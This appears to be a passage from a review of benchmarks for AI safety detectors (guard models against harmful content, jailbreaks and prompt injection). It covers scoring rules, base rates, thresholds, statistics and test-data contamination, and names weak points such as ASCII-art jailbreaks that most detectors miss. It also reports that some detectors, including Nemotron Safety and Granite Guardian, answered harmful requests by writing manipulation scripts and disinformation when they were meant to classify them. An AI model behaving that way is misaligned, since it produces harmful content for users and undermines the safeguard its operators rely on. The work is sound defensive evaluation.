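Waibl and colleagues run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, in which the 8-billion-parameter version catches 94.9% of the harmful input prompts. In loose mode it would catch 82.3%, and if both sizes of Qwen3Guard were run that way, it would fall from first place to sixteenth of 24. The difference between the modes is about 139 prompts that the model labelled controversial, although the team had tried to exclude borderline cases from the set.

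Strict mode caused no false alarms on BELLS-O's everyday requests, although it lowers F1 on ToxicChat. It is a reasonable choice for BELLS-O, but the resulting rank applies to Qwen3Guard only in strict mode. Publishing a row for each mode would make that clear.

### When a detector gives no verdict

A reply may contain no label because a generalist judge refuses to discuss the item, the provider's filter blocks the request, or the reply is cut off before the label appears. BELLS-O accepts a reply that begins with the label and counts a provider block as a verdict of "harmful". It excludes everything else (written refusals, errors, and unreadable or truncated replies) from the rates.

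Excluding prompts without a verdict hardly matters for most systems, but it matters a great deal for gpt-oss-20b, which gave a verdict on only 13,960 of the 19,049 jailbreak-test prompts. The missing ones were mostly harmful. On the team's own jailbreak set, the model gave a verdict on 4,213 of 5,507 harmful prompts and caught 70.0% of those. A real product has to either allow or block every message. Allowing those without a verdict lowers the detection rate to about 54%. Blocking them raises it to about 77%, but also raises the false-positive rate on that set from 6.1% to about 13%. Waibl and colleagues state that their rates describe how often a system is right when it answers, but a reader who looks only at the 70.0% could miss this.

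Provider blocks make it unclear whether the test is measuring the model or the provider's filter. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the 100 input prompts on harm to minors, Google's service blocked about 42 of them in each run, so much of the model's 97.0% detection rate in that category comes from that filter. Anthropic's blocks lower the Claude models' scores, because they also stop harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate on the jailbreak sets is 14.4% if blocks count as verdicts and 3.5% if they are excluded. Counting blocks seems right for someone buying the hosted service, since they will happen in production too, but someone studying the model's own judgement would want to exclude them.

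A detector can also answer the request instead of classifying it. Young found this in 13.6% of Nemotron Safety 8B's replies and 11.1% of Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's. These replies included scripts for manipulating people, disinformation articles and instructions that the detector should have flagged. Young identified them with a program that looked for long, conversational text, and checked a sample by hand. The run capped replies at 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, so none of them can have been long.

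Young suggests that such detectors fall back on their original training as chat assistants, and warns that a defence could become a source of harmful content. That warning seems overstated for most products. The surrounding software reads the verdict and never shows the detector's text to the user, so the more likely problem is a missing verdict.

The harness may have caused part of the problem. In the prompt-style experiment, 13% to 21% of Nemotron's outputs contained no readable verdict. Waibl and colleagues ran the same version of the model in its native format and got a verdict on all 1,400 input prompts and on 1,294 of 1,300 outputs. Young's set contains many more jailbreaks, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But NVIDIA's template places the user's message inside a longer instruction to classify it, and a model that receives the message as an ordinary chat turn may well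 reply to it instead of classifying it. Young's accuracy measure, the share of prompts on which the verdict matches the expected one, also counts an unreadable reply as an error, whereas BELLS-O would have excluded it.

### Timing and pricing a verdict

Artificial Analysis measured latency on 450 prompts, 150 from each set, after discarding 20 warm-up requests per detector. It sent one request at a time and waited for the full reply. All the detectors except OpenAI's moderation service ran on NVIDIA B200 GPUs and were timed on the machine that ran them, so their latencies are comparable. The latency of OpenAI's service also includes a trip over the internet and depends on hardware that OpenAI chooses.

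BELLS-O has this problem on a larger scale, because more than half of its systems are hosted. Waibl and colleagues called the hosted systems from a single server in the United States and timed the local ones on an H100 GPU, with no network time. On content moderation, the specialised detectors were about five times as fast as the generalist judges. Among hosted systems alone, they were about three times as fast, so part of the fivefold difference came from where the models ran.

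Averages also hide the effect of long texts. PIGuard's published average is 0.21 seconds per prompt, but it took about 0.03 seconds on five of the six jailbreak and injection sets and 1.1 seconds on the sixth, which contains long prompts collected online. ThinkGuard's time of 0.18 seconds on input prompts, which looks typical for its size, comes from a run with a lower token limit than the runs that measured detection.

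Costs are even harder to compare. The team multiplied the number of tokens by the provider's list price for hosted models, and the running time by the GPU's hourly rent for local ones. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version takes 0.19 seconds per prompt on a GPU that rents for $2.39 an hour, or about $0.13 per 1,000 prompts. The hosted gpt-oss-120b costs $0.064 per 1,000, so Qwen3Guard appears to be about twice as expensive.

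However, the host's price already reflects the savings from serving many customers at once, while Qwen3Guard's figure assumes a GPU that handles one prompt at a time. When the team processed prompts in batches of 512 on a cheaper GPU, Qwen3Guard's cost fell to $0.004 per 1,000, about a fifteenth of the hosted model's. Across the ten local content-moderation detectors, this setup cut the cost by a median factor of 26, partly because the GPU's rent was lower.

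A deployer can't get both that price and the 0.19-second latency, because each request has to wait for its whole batch. At the measured rate of 10.3 milliseconds per prompt, a batch of 512 takes about five seconds. Low traffic raises the cost per prompt. Renting the $2.39 GPU around the clock costs about $57 a day, which at 10,000 prompts a day is $5.74 per 1,000, or roughly 90 times the price of the hosted model.

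## Turning verdicts into a ranking

Once the harness has recorded a verdict, a time and a price for every item, the next step is to decide which detector did best. The answer can depend on the scoring rule, even when the verdicts are the same, and under a single rule it can change with the share of attacks.

### How the base rate changes the result

Waibl and colleagues ran PIGuard and Lakera Guard on two public sets of prompt injections and averaged the results. PIGuard caught 92.1% of the attacks and flagged 0.3% of the harmless prompts, while Lakera Guard caught 95.6% and flagged 14.4%. Lakera Guard ranks higher by detection rate, but PIGuard ranks higher by F1 on a set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, by about 0.96 to 0.91.

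Few products receive an attack for every harmless prompt. The precision an operator sees depends on the base rate:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Suppose that a product receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1% are attacks. The measured rates then give these counts:

| | PIGuard | Lakera Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught, of 1,000 | 921 | 956 |
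| Attacks missed | 79 | 44 |
| Harmless prompts flagged, of 99,000 | 297 | 14,256 |
| Precision | 76% | 6% |
| F1 | 0.83 | 0.12 |

Lakera Guard would stop 35 more attacks than PIGuard but raise 13,959 more false alarms, or about 400 for each extra attack stopped. Under these assumptions, an operator should prefer Lakera Guard only if one missed attack does more harm than about 400 false alarms. That might be true for an assistant that can send money, but probably not for a shopping chatbot.

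A high base rate has the opposite effect, giving Lakera Guard the higher F1 on any set in which attacks make up more than about 79% of the items. Such sets are realistic, since most of GuardBench's English prompt sets contain no safe items. On a set like that, Lakera Guard would lead by about 0.98 to 0.96.

The 1% is an assumption, and false-positive rates in real traffic may also be quite different. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's report on its own detector, cites another team's test of Lakera Guard on deepset, one of the two sets behind the 14.4%. That team found a false-positive rate of 0.7%, while Waibl's group found 16.0%. The other team's F1 of 0.823 implies a detection rate of about 71%, compared with 91.6% in BELLS-O, so the two teams probably tested different versions or settings. With the other team's rates, about half of Lakera Guard's alerts in the example would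 be correct. Lakera advertises a false-positive rate of 0.1% to 0.2%, but according to *GATE AI*, that figure comes from an internal benchmark and assumes calibration for each customer. To know the workload, an operator has to measure it on a sample of the product's own traffic.

### Choosing a scoring rule

F1 counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so the mix of harmful and harmless items determines how much each error rate affects the score. BELLS-O's four jailbreak sets contain 17,104 harmful prompts and only 1,945 harmless ones. If a tester pooled them, the published rates would give GPT-5.2 an F1 of 0.947. A detector that flagged every prompt would get 0.946, and Lakera Guard, which flags most of the harmless ones, would get 0.930. Artificial Analysis publishes detection rate and specificity separately, so a detector that flagged everything would show a specificity of zero.

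Harsh and colleagues ranked their 14 detectors by detection rate alone, but a detector that flags everything would come first in such a ranking. BELLS-O's tables also order systems by detection rate, which puts Lakera Guard first for jailbreaks despite its many false alarms on harmless requests in wrappers. The tables include the false-positive rate, but a reader who copies only the order will be misled.

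Another option is to report a Pareto frontier, the detectors that no rival beats on one measure without losing on another. On detection and false positives, six of the 19 systems in the jailbreak test are on it:

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per prompt | Dollars per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 | 1.049 |
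| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 14.7% | 2.46 | 0.136 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% | 0.94 | 0.941 |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 | 0.105 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68.2% | 6.1% | 0.98 | 0.195 |

If latency and cost count too, more systems are on the frontier. Grok 4.1 Fast, for example, does slightly worse than GPT-5.4 on both kinds of error, but it answers in 0.66 seconds and costs about a tenth as much. The times and prices are averages over the combined jailbreak and prompt-injection sets.

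A Pareto frontier excludes bad choices but doesn't identify a single best system, and it can include systems that hardly anyone would want. Claude Haiku 4.5 is on the frontier for prompt injection because it has the lowest false-positive rate, 0.1%, although it catches only about a third of the attacks. Waibl and colleagues therefore use the term "deployable frontier" for the Pareto-optimal systems whose trade-off would hold up at scale. They exclude Lakera Guard from it for jailbreaks, which seems right, but this is a judgement about what operators will tolerate and doesn't follow from the definition of a Pareto frontier.

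A tester can make this judgement explicit by setting a maximum false-positive rate and ranking the systems that meet it by detection rate. In the jailbreak test, GPT-5 mini wins at a limit of 10%, gpt-oss-120b at 15%, and GPT-5.2 at 20%. No system meets a limit of 5%. This rule is probably the most useful one for an operator who knows how many false alarms the staff can handle. However, it excludes a system just over the limit even if a slightly different threshold would have brought it under. BELLS-O records only yes-or-no verdicts, so its results don't show how many attacks GPT-5.2 would catch at a false-positive rate of 10%.

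Finally, a benchmark can combine its measures into one score, as Waibl and colleagues say CircleGuardBench does with accuracy, speed and resistance to attacks. They object that a composite score hides which detector to pick for a given latency budget. A system that catches 95% of attacks but costs a dollar and adds three seconds per call can't replace one that catches 90%, costs a tenth of a cent and adds 100 milliseconds.

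However, BELLS-O's live leaderboard ranks systems by an equal-weight combination of detection rate, false-positive rate, latency and cost, according to CeSIA's documentation, which may predate the paper's argument. Visitors can change the weights and view the Pareto frontier, but the default order still matters because many will never change it.

Equal weights also don't settle the order, because percentages, seconds and dollars need a common scale. The two prompt-injection detectors both averaged 0.21 seconds, but PIGuard cost $0.019 per 1,000 prompts and Lakera Guard's free tier cost nothing. If the score averages their ranks on the four measures, Lakera Guard wins, because it comes first on detection and cost, ties on latency and loses only on false positives. If the score adds the percentages of misses and false positives, so that lower is better, PIGuard wins with 8.2 against Lakera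 Guard's 18.8. Lakera Guard's zero cost is also doubtful, because a free tier has a quota and a business with real traffic would have to pay.

### One threshold for all datasets

Many detectors compute a score, which lets a tester choose the threshold after seeing the results. If the tester chooses a new threshold for each dataset, each result shows the detector at its best, but no single threshold would give a customer all those results. The Qwen3Guard average that used the better mode on each dataset has the same flaw. Goehausen and Sousa consider per-dataset thresholds and undisclosed operating points a systematic weakness of published tests of jailbreak and injection detectors.

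They tested Gate, a detector from their company, Constellation Network, on 12,111 prompts from 16 public datasets. They divided the prompts into five parts and scored each part with a model trained on the other four. Then they chose the threshold with the highest F1 among those that flagged at most 1% of the harmless prompts. They applied this threshold, the global operating point, to every dataset.

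The limit on false positives matters a lot. The table compares the threshold chosen under this limit with the one that maximises F1 without it. The last column applies the same rates to traffic in which 1% of prompts are attacks.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 in the test | F1 at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% false positives | 95.4% | 1.0% | 0.974 | 0.65 |
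| Highest F1, no limit | 98.9% | 4.2% | 0.987 | 0.32 |

About 73% of the test prompts are attacks, so F1 barely changes when false alarms increase fourfold. The thresholds that maximised F1 in the five training runs ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, yet F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%. Goehausen and Sousa describe these thresholds as tightly clustered, but the range is wide. It is better read as a sign that F1 on this mix of prompts gives little guidance about where to set the threshold.

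Their report also shows roughly how much tuning the threshold for each dataset helps. On BIPIA, a set of 125 prompts with injections hidden in other content, Gate has an F1 of 80.2 out of 100 at the global threshold and trails a rival's self-reported 88.0. With a threshold chosen for that dataset, Gate gets 91.9 and leads. On ILION-Bench, its score rises from 74.6 to 83.6.

Goehausen and Sousa get these higher scores from what they call matched comparisons. Rivals publish results at different false-positive rates, so they move Gate's threshold until Gate's rate on the dataset equals the rival's, and then compare F1 or detection. This is sound because a rival with a looser threshold would otherwise get credit for catching more attacks. But they choose the matched threshold on the same items they then score, which they admit overstates the result somewhat. In the main comparison with the best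 rival, they also print the matched figure only where matching improved Gate's score.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The rivals' figures come from publications rather than new runs, and Gate was trained on other items from the same datasets. The 1% limit holds only across the 16 sets combined. Gate flags 2.7% of the prompts in NotInject, a set of harmless prompts meant to provoke false alarms. The report is therefore more useful for its scoring rule than as evidence of Gate's rank.

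A neutral benchmark could apply the rule to every detector that returns a score, ideally choosing the thresholds on items not used in the final test. But a hosted service that returns only a yes or no would have to stay at the operating point its vendor chose.

### When two scores are too close to call

Any detection rate depends partly on which prompts happened to be in the test. On BELLS-O's 1,100 harmful input prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard caught 94.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 93.4% to 96.1%. If the prompts were a random sample of a larger population, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate about 95% of the time. Waibl and colleagues calculate them with the Wilson method. The simpler textbook formula would give an interval of zero width to a detector that raised no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts, even though so small a test can't prove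 that it never raises any.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two detectors are equally good. Both judged the same prompts, so a sharper comparison looks only at the prompts on which they disagreed. This is McNemar's test. Let b be the number of harmful prompts that only the first detector caught and c the number that only the second caught. If the two are equally good, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

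(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a larger value means that chance is a less plausible explanation. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven between equally good detectors. The table compares Qwen3Guard with the four systems closest to it.

| Rival | Rival's detection rate | Only Qwen3Guard caught | Only the rival caught | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 40 | 23 | 4.1 | 0.044 |
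| Granite Guardian | 93.1% | 29 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.002 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 46 | 25 | 5.6 | 0.018 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 92.9% | 34 | 12 | 9.6 | 0.002 |

A tester who makes many comparisons will find some "significant" differences by luck. The five leading systems form ten pairs, so Waibl and colleagues apply the Bonferroni correction, dividing the usual cut-off of 0.05 by ten and requiring a p-value below 0.005. By this standard, Granite Guardian and PolyGuard-Qwen are significantly worse than the leader, Qwen3Guard, while gpt-oss-120b and Ministral 3B are not. The paper's "top group" consists of the leader and the systems it doesn't significantly beat.

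PolyGuard-Qwen and Ministral 3B have the same average, but only Ministral 3B is in the group. Qwen3Guard leads each of them by about 20 prompts, but it disagrees with Ministral 3B on 71 prompts and with PolyGuard-Qwen on only 46. A lead of that size is weaker evidence when there are more disagreements.

A system just outside the group can be about as good as one inside it. Granite Guardian is outside and gpt-oss-120b is inside, but in a direct comparison they split their disagreements 34 to 31. The group also depends on how many comparisons the tester corrects for. Correcting for all 276 pairs of the 24 systems would bring Granite Guardian and PolyGuard-Qwen back into the group.

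For jailbreaks, the test needs a further adjustment because many prompts are variants of the same request. The 8,233 harmful prompts in the BET set come from only ten requests, and a detector that recognises one variant will often recognise the others. Waibl and colleagues estimate that this makes the variance about 53 times as large as it would be if the prompts were independent, so the set provides roughly as much information as 155 independent prompts. GPT-5.2's detection rate on BET is 94.8%, with an interval from 90.1% to 99.6%. After the adjustment, two of the ten comparisons among the jailbreak leaders are no longer significant.

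The prompt-injection result is also a tie. Lakera Guard leads PIGuard in detection by 3.5 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.1, and the p-value of 0.009 is below the usual cut-off but above the corrected one. The false-positive rates clearly differ, with intervals of 12.4% to 16.4% for Lakera Guard and 0.1% to 0.5% for PIGuard. Lakera Guard's 35 extra catches in the worked example are therefore uncertain, but its thousands of extra false alarms are well established, at least for prompts like these.

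Goehausen and Sousa could not use McNemar's test because they had only the rivals' published totals. Instead, they redrew Gate's results at random 10,000 times, keeping the number of attacks and harmless prompts in each dataset fixed, and took the middle 95% of the resulting scores as an interval. If a rival's published score falls inside it, they call the comparison "within noise". This method accounts for the uncertainty in Gate's score but mostly ignores the uncertainty in the rival's.

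None of these methods accounts for changes in the products. Over about six months, Lakera Guard's detection rate on BELLS-O's output set rose by 7.8 points and its false-positive rate on inputs rose from 16.0% to 20.3%, most likely because of a vendor update. GPT-5.2's detection rate on inputs fell by 4.3 points for reasons that Waibl and colleagues could not identify. These shifts are larger than the gaps that determine the top groups, so a ranking of hosted services can go out of date within months.

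### BELLS-O's main results

The table lists the top groups for content moderation and prompt injection. Prices assume one prompt at a time. Prices in brackets are for local models that process prompts in large batches.

| Task and detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Seconds per prompt | Dollars per 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Moderation, input** | | | | |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | 0.129 (0.004) |
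| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | 0.064 |
| Ministral 3B | 92.9% | 1.7% | 0.43 | 0.029 |
| **Moderation, output** | | | | |
| Ministral 3B | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 | 0.014 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | 0.086 (0.011) |
| GPT-5.2 | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | 0.950 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 | 0.107 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 | 0.243 (0.003) |
| **Prompt injection** | | | | |
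| Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.21 | free tier |
| PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 | 0.019 |

The best detectors of each type tie on moderation, so the main reason to prefer a specialised one is speed. Ministral 3B, a small general model from Mistral, nominally leads on outputs, but it is the only one of these detectors with a substantial false-positive rate. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless answers, and the share of harmful answers it catches is not significantly different from Ministral 3B's.

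The overall rates hide large differences between categories of harm. Waibl and colleagues list 30 cases in which a system's detection rate for one category is at least 20 percentage points below its overall rate on the same set. GPT-5.2 caught 89.5% of all harmful input prompts but only 66.6% of those about self-harm, which places it 19th of 24 systems in that category. OpenAI's free moderation service caught 74.1% overall but 87.4% of the self-harm prompts. Each category has only 100 prompts, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. A mental-health service that chose by overall detection rate could easily buy a system that is weak on self-harm.

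Lakera Guard is alone in the top group for jailbreaks because membership depends only on detection. The other systems in the earlier table are all generalist judges. The median judge raises fewer false alarms than the median specialised detector and catches more attacks on three of the four jailbreak sets. The exception is In-the-Wild, where the specialised detectors' median detection rate is 91.8% and the judges' is about 73%. That set has no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how many false alarms come with the specialised detectors' higher detection rate.

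Newer or larger models from the same family are not reliably better at catching jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues compared six such pairs, and the newer or larger model flagged fewer harmless requests in five but caught fewer attacks in three. For example, GPT-5.4's false-positive rate is 3.4 points lower than GPT-5.2's, but its detection rate is also 4.1 points lower. This looks more like a different operating point than a difference in detector quality, yet a ranking by detection rate alone would place GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2.

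When the request is drawn as ASCII art, 17 of the 19 systems catch less than half of the harmful prompts. PIGuard catches 90% and LLM Guard catches all of them, but they also flag 88% and 100% of the harmless prompts drawn the same way, so they are responding to the format rather than to harmful content.

The specialised detectors' lead on prompt injection depends heavily on the deepset dataset, which mixes English and German prompts and often contains instructions that would do little harm. PIGuard caught 85.2% of the attacks there, and no generalist judge caught more than 50.0%. On the other dataset, Malignant, PIGuard caught 99.0% and GPT-5.2 caught 96.0%. The judges were prompted to assess only harm, so a judge that correctly classified an injected instruction as harmless was still scored as missing an attack.

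### How the claims changed between versions

In an earlier abstract for ICML 2026, Waibl and colleagues drew bolder conclusions from 28 systems. They called specialised detectors "operationally dominant" on moderation, reporting that these had about the same detection rate as frontier LLMs, ran 5 to 10 times as fast and cost about a tenth as much. On jailbreaks, they reported that frontier LLMs had higher detection rates and lower false-positive rates, but cost 10 to 50 times as much and took 5 to 10 times as long.

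The later version covers 33 systems and adds confidence intervals, with repeated runs for moderation. It reports a roughly fivefold speed advantage on moderation and replaces the claim of a tenfold cost advantage with the conclusion that cost depends more on the serving setup than on the type of detector. The figures for input moderation support this change. With one prompt at a time, Qwen3Guard costs about a quarter as much as GPT-5.2 but over four times as much as Ministral 3B. With large batches on a cheaper GPU, it costs less than a hundredth as much as GPT-5.2 and about a seventh as much as Ministral 3B. A buyer who read only the abstract might have ruled out cheap generalist judges without good reason.

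In the newer version, closed frontier models still cost one to two orders of magnitude more than specialised detectors for jailbreaks, and the gap in median latency grows to 37 times, again partly because the local detectors' times include no network delay. The generalist judges now lead in detection on only three of the four jailbreak sets. The newer version also reports prompt injection separately, while CeSIA's harness still treats it as part of the jailbreak task. A single score for both would have hidden the specialised detectors' lead on injection.

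## How test data leaks into training

A ranking is useful only if the detectors were not trained on the test items. When a detector's training data contains those items or close variants, its score partly measures memory, and a buyer whose users write new prompts will get worse results than the score implied. This overlap, called contamination, can happen without cheating, because developers need labelled harmful prompts and many of the best-labelled ones are in public test sets.

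Test data leaks into training in four main ways. Test items can enter the training data directly, or as part of another dataset that reused them. Training and test items can come from the same source, so the detector learns patterns specific to that source. A model related to the detector may also have generated the test items.

### Exact copies

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) describe a small Polish detector that sorts harmful text into hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Before testing it on public benchmarks, they searched its training pool for the benchmarks' texts. One benchmark, PL-Guard, has 900 hand-labelled items, 200 of them safe. The pool already contained 899 of the 900, along with 765 of the 900 items in an adversarial version of the same test.

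On the contaminated test, the detector separated unsafe from safe text with an F1 of 0.997, flagged 1.0% of safe items and performed no worse on the adversarial version. On PolyGuardPrompts-PL, a Polish set with no exact copies in the pool, its F1 was 0.562 and it flagged 35.7% of safe items. No one could have predicted these results from the contaminated test alone, but the gap probably overstates the effect of memorisation, because PolyGuardPrompts-PL is largely machine-translated and some of its labels are doubtful.

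The leak seems to have been an accident. Carefully labeled datasets are attractive for training as well as testing, and the team had added PL-Guard's test files to the pool as ordinary training sources. It discovered the problem only when it compared the texts.

A benchmark can also influence a detector's training even when no items are copied. Górski and colleagues found no exact copies of their main benchmark, Gadzi Język, which has 520 unsafe prompts. But they had noticed that most of its prompts are commands, such as "devise a strategy", while most of their training texts were statements, so they generated extra training prompts in the benchmark's style. Without these extra prompts, the average F1 over the five categories fell from 0.633 to 0.472. They also chose their best model by its score on this benchmark, which they acknowledge as a source of bias. Training on commands is sensible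 because people send them to chatbots, but a good score on Gadzi Język is weak evidence of how well the detector handles prompts in a style the team hadn't prepared for.

### Copies inside other datasets

KLEJ CBD, a Polish test for cyberbullying, takes its items from an older collection called PolEval. Górski and colleagues had trained on PolEval data, and 149 of the test's 1,000 items were in their training data. They removed those items from the test and got an F1 of 0.671 on the remaining 851.

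Benchmarks commonly reuse published datasets. GuardBench is mostly a pool of them, and 420 of BELLS-O's 1,100 harmful input prompts came from published sets. A developer who trains on one of those sources may have trained on part of the benchmark without opening it. Overlap can also differ greatly between tests. According to *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, 27.1% of a Russian prompt-injection test overlapped with that detector's training data, including 200 word-for-word matches, compared with 3.2% of ToxicChat.

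Test prompts written by a language model can also contain copies. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 50 test prompts, and they warn that it may have reproduced well-known public attacks. Protectai-v2, a public prompt-injection detector, had an F1 of 1.000 on this set but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, which has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Neves and colleagues take the drop as evidence that protectai-v2 had memorised public attacks.

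This is weak evidence of memorisation. JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, which contain no injection even when they ask for something harmful, so a prompt-injection detector should let them through. The F1 of zero is also odd. It is supposed to be the best F1 at any threshold, but flagging all 200 prompts would give 0.67, so the search can't have included the lowest thresholds. Neves and colleagues also infer memorisation from the two scores rather than by comparing the 50 prompts with protectai-v2's training data.

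### Training and test items from one source

A common way to test a detector is to split a dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. Although no item appears in both parts, both come from the same source, so the detector can learn to recognise the source instead of the attack.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this helps, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Its main detector is a linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to the numbers that Llama 3.1 8B computes in its last layer when it processes each prompt.

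The results are in AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots detection rate against false-positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and ranking every malicious prompt above every harmless one gives an AUC of 1.

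| How Fomin tested the probe | AUC |
|---|---|
| Cross-validation: train on four fifths of the mixed data, test on the last fifth, rotate | 0.996 |
| Official test splits of six of the datasets | 0.997 |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | 0.912 |

For the last row, Fomin merged two similar datasets, then held out each dataset in turn, trained on the others, scored the held-out one, and pooled the scores. The AUC is 8.4 points lower than in cross-validation. The probe misranks about one pair of prompts in 250 when its training data includes their sources, and about one in 11 when it doesn't. Across four language models, the drop in AUC ranges from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

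The make-up of the datasets explains much of this. Six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, such as e-mails from the energy company Enron. A detector can therefore do well by learning that anything resembling an office e-mail is safe. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the source of each prompt, and it was right 96.6% of the time.

Fomin also looked for the shortcuts inside the probe. This analysis uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The probe gives each feature j a weight w_j, and a new weight w_j(−i) when Fomin retrains it without dataset i. The feature's retention is the smallest ratio over all datasets:

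r_j = min over i of w_j(−i) / w_j

A feature that keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out has a retention near 1 and probably reflects something real about attacks. A feature with a retention near zero or negative was useful only because of one dataset. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts of this second kind.

The 8.4 points are only a rough measure of the inflation. Some datasets contain a type of attack that is rare in the others, such as instructions hidden in the output of a software tool, and a detector that has never seen this type would do worse even if it had learned no shortcuts. The pooled AUC also mixes scores from many separately trained probes. A score of 0.7 may mean different things for different probes, and this alone could lower the AUC. Accuracy on single datasets avoids the pooling problem, and it still fell on all six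 datasets with official test splits, by between 1.2 and 25.4 points.

The gap also appears on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt rather than only one, with a weighted gap of 12.5 points across five such datasets. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the training examples and removing the directions that identify a dataset, but none closed the gap.

Much published evidence comes from same-source tests, including the Gate detector's F1 of 0.974. An independent tester can't rerun such a test with whole datasets left out of training, because that requires retraining the detector. The tester can instead add items from a source that no developer has used.

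### Test items written by a relative

In the first run of BELLS-O, Ministral 3B caught about 97% of the harmful input prompts, the best result by a wide margin. Waibl and colleagues found this suspicious because an uncensored Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts. Ministral had not seen these prompts in training, but the team attributes its score to statistical regularities that every language model leaves in its writing and that a related model can pick up.

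To remove the fingerprint, the team collected pairs of texts, each with a human original and a Mistral model's rewording of it. It trained a model from outside the Mistral family to turn the rewordings back into the originals, then ran the 380 synthetic prompts through it. Using an outside model matters because a rewording model related to one of the detectors could have replaced one fingerprint with another.

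Ministral's detection rate then fell from 97% to 94%, while no other detector's score changed much. The drop equals about 33 of the 1,100 harmful prompts. The team had changed only 380 of them, so Ministral's detection rate on those fell by about nine points.

The fingerprint explanation is plausible, because other detectors should also have scored worse if the rewording had only made the prompts harder. But the evidence for it comes from one model in one early run. In the final set, synthetic prompts are still slightly easier than the rest for 20 of the 24 detectors, with a median difference of 2.8 points. The difference for the Mistral models is between 1.2 and 4.9 points, so they no longer stand out. Waibl and colleagues did not directly check whether a model could still recognise the generator.

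This route matters more as testers rely on language models to write items. Language models wrote all of GuardSet-X's unsafe examples, for instance. This route is also the hardest for a developer to notice, because the training data can be clean. A fairly easy check is to reword a sample of the test and see whether one detector's score drops while the others' scores don't.

### Young's gap between public and new prompts

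Young tested ten detectors on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, a fall of 57.2 points. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that the large gaps reflect overfitting to public benchmarks or contamination, but acknowledges that the study can't prove contamination. He also suggests that Granite Guardian 3.2 5B may be the better choice where new attacks are likely.

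Part of the gap comes from the mix of prompts. The public set has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, while the new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless ones. A detector that lets nearly everything through classifies nearly all harmless prompts correctly, but these make up a much smaller share of the new set, so its accuracy falls there even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Young also reports each detector's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, which is enough to work out detection rates for each set. The ranges in the table allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

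| Detector | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3 8B's 26-point gap nearly disappears. It catches about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Qwen3Guard's gap remains, because it does about equally well on harmful and harmless public prompts.

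Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's small gap is not strong evidence in its favour either. It correctly flagged 49.9% of all harmful prompts and wrongly allowed 12.5%. The remaining 38% or so produced no readable verdict and were counted as errors. Its steady score of about 50% probably reflects how the harness prompted it and read its replies more than how well it generalises.

Qwen3Guard may have done so much worse on the new prompts partly because they differ in kind from the public ones. A typical public prompt asks for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency. In one of the new prompts, someone claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get into the vendor database. A real contractor might ask the same thing, so it isn't obvious that a detector should block it. Young reports almost perfect agreement between annotators on the new labels, but annotators who share a definition of harm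 can agree with each other and still disagree with Qwen's policy. Young also wrote the prompts to be hard to catch and mentions this as a possible bias.

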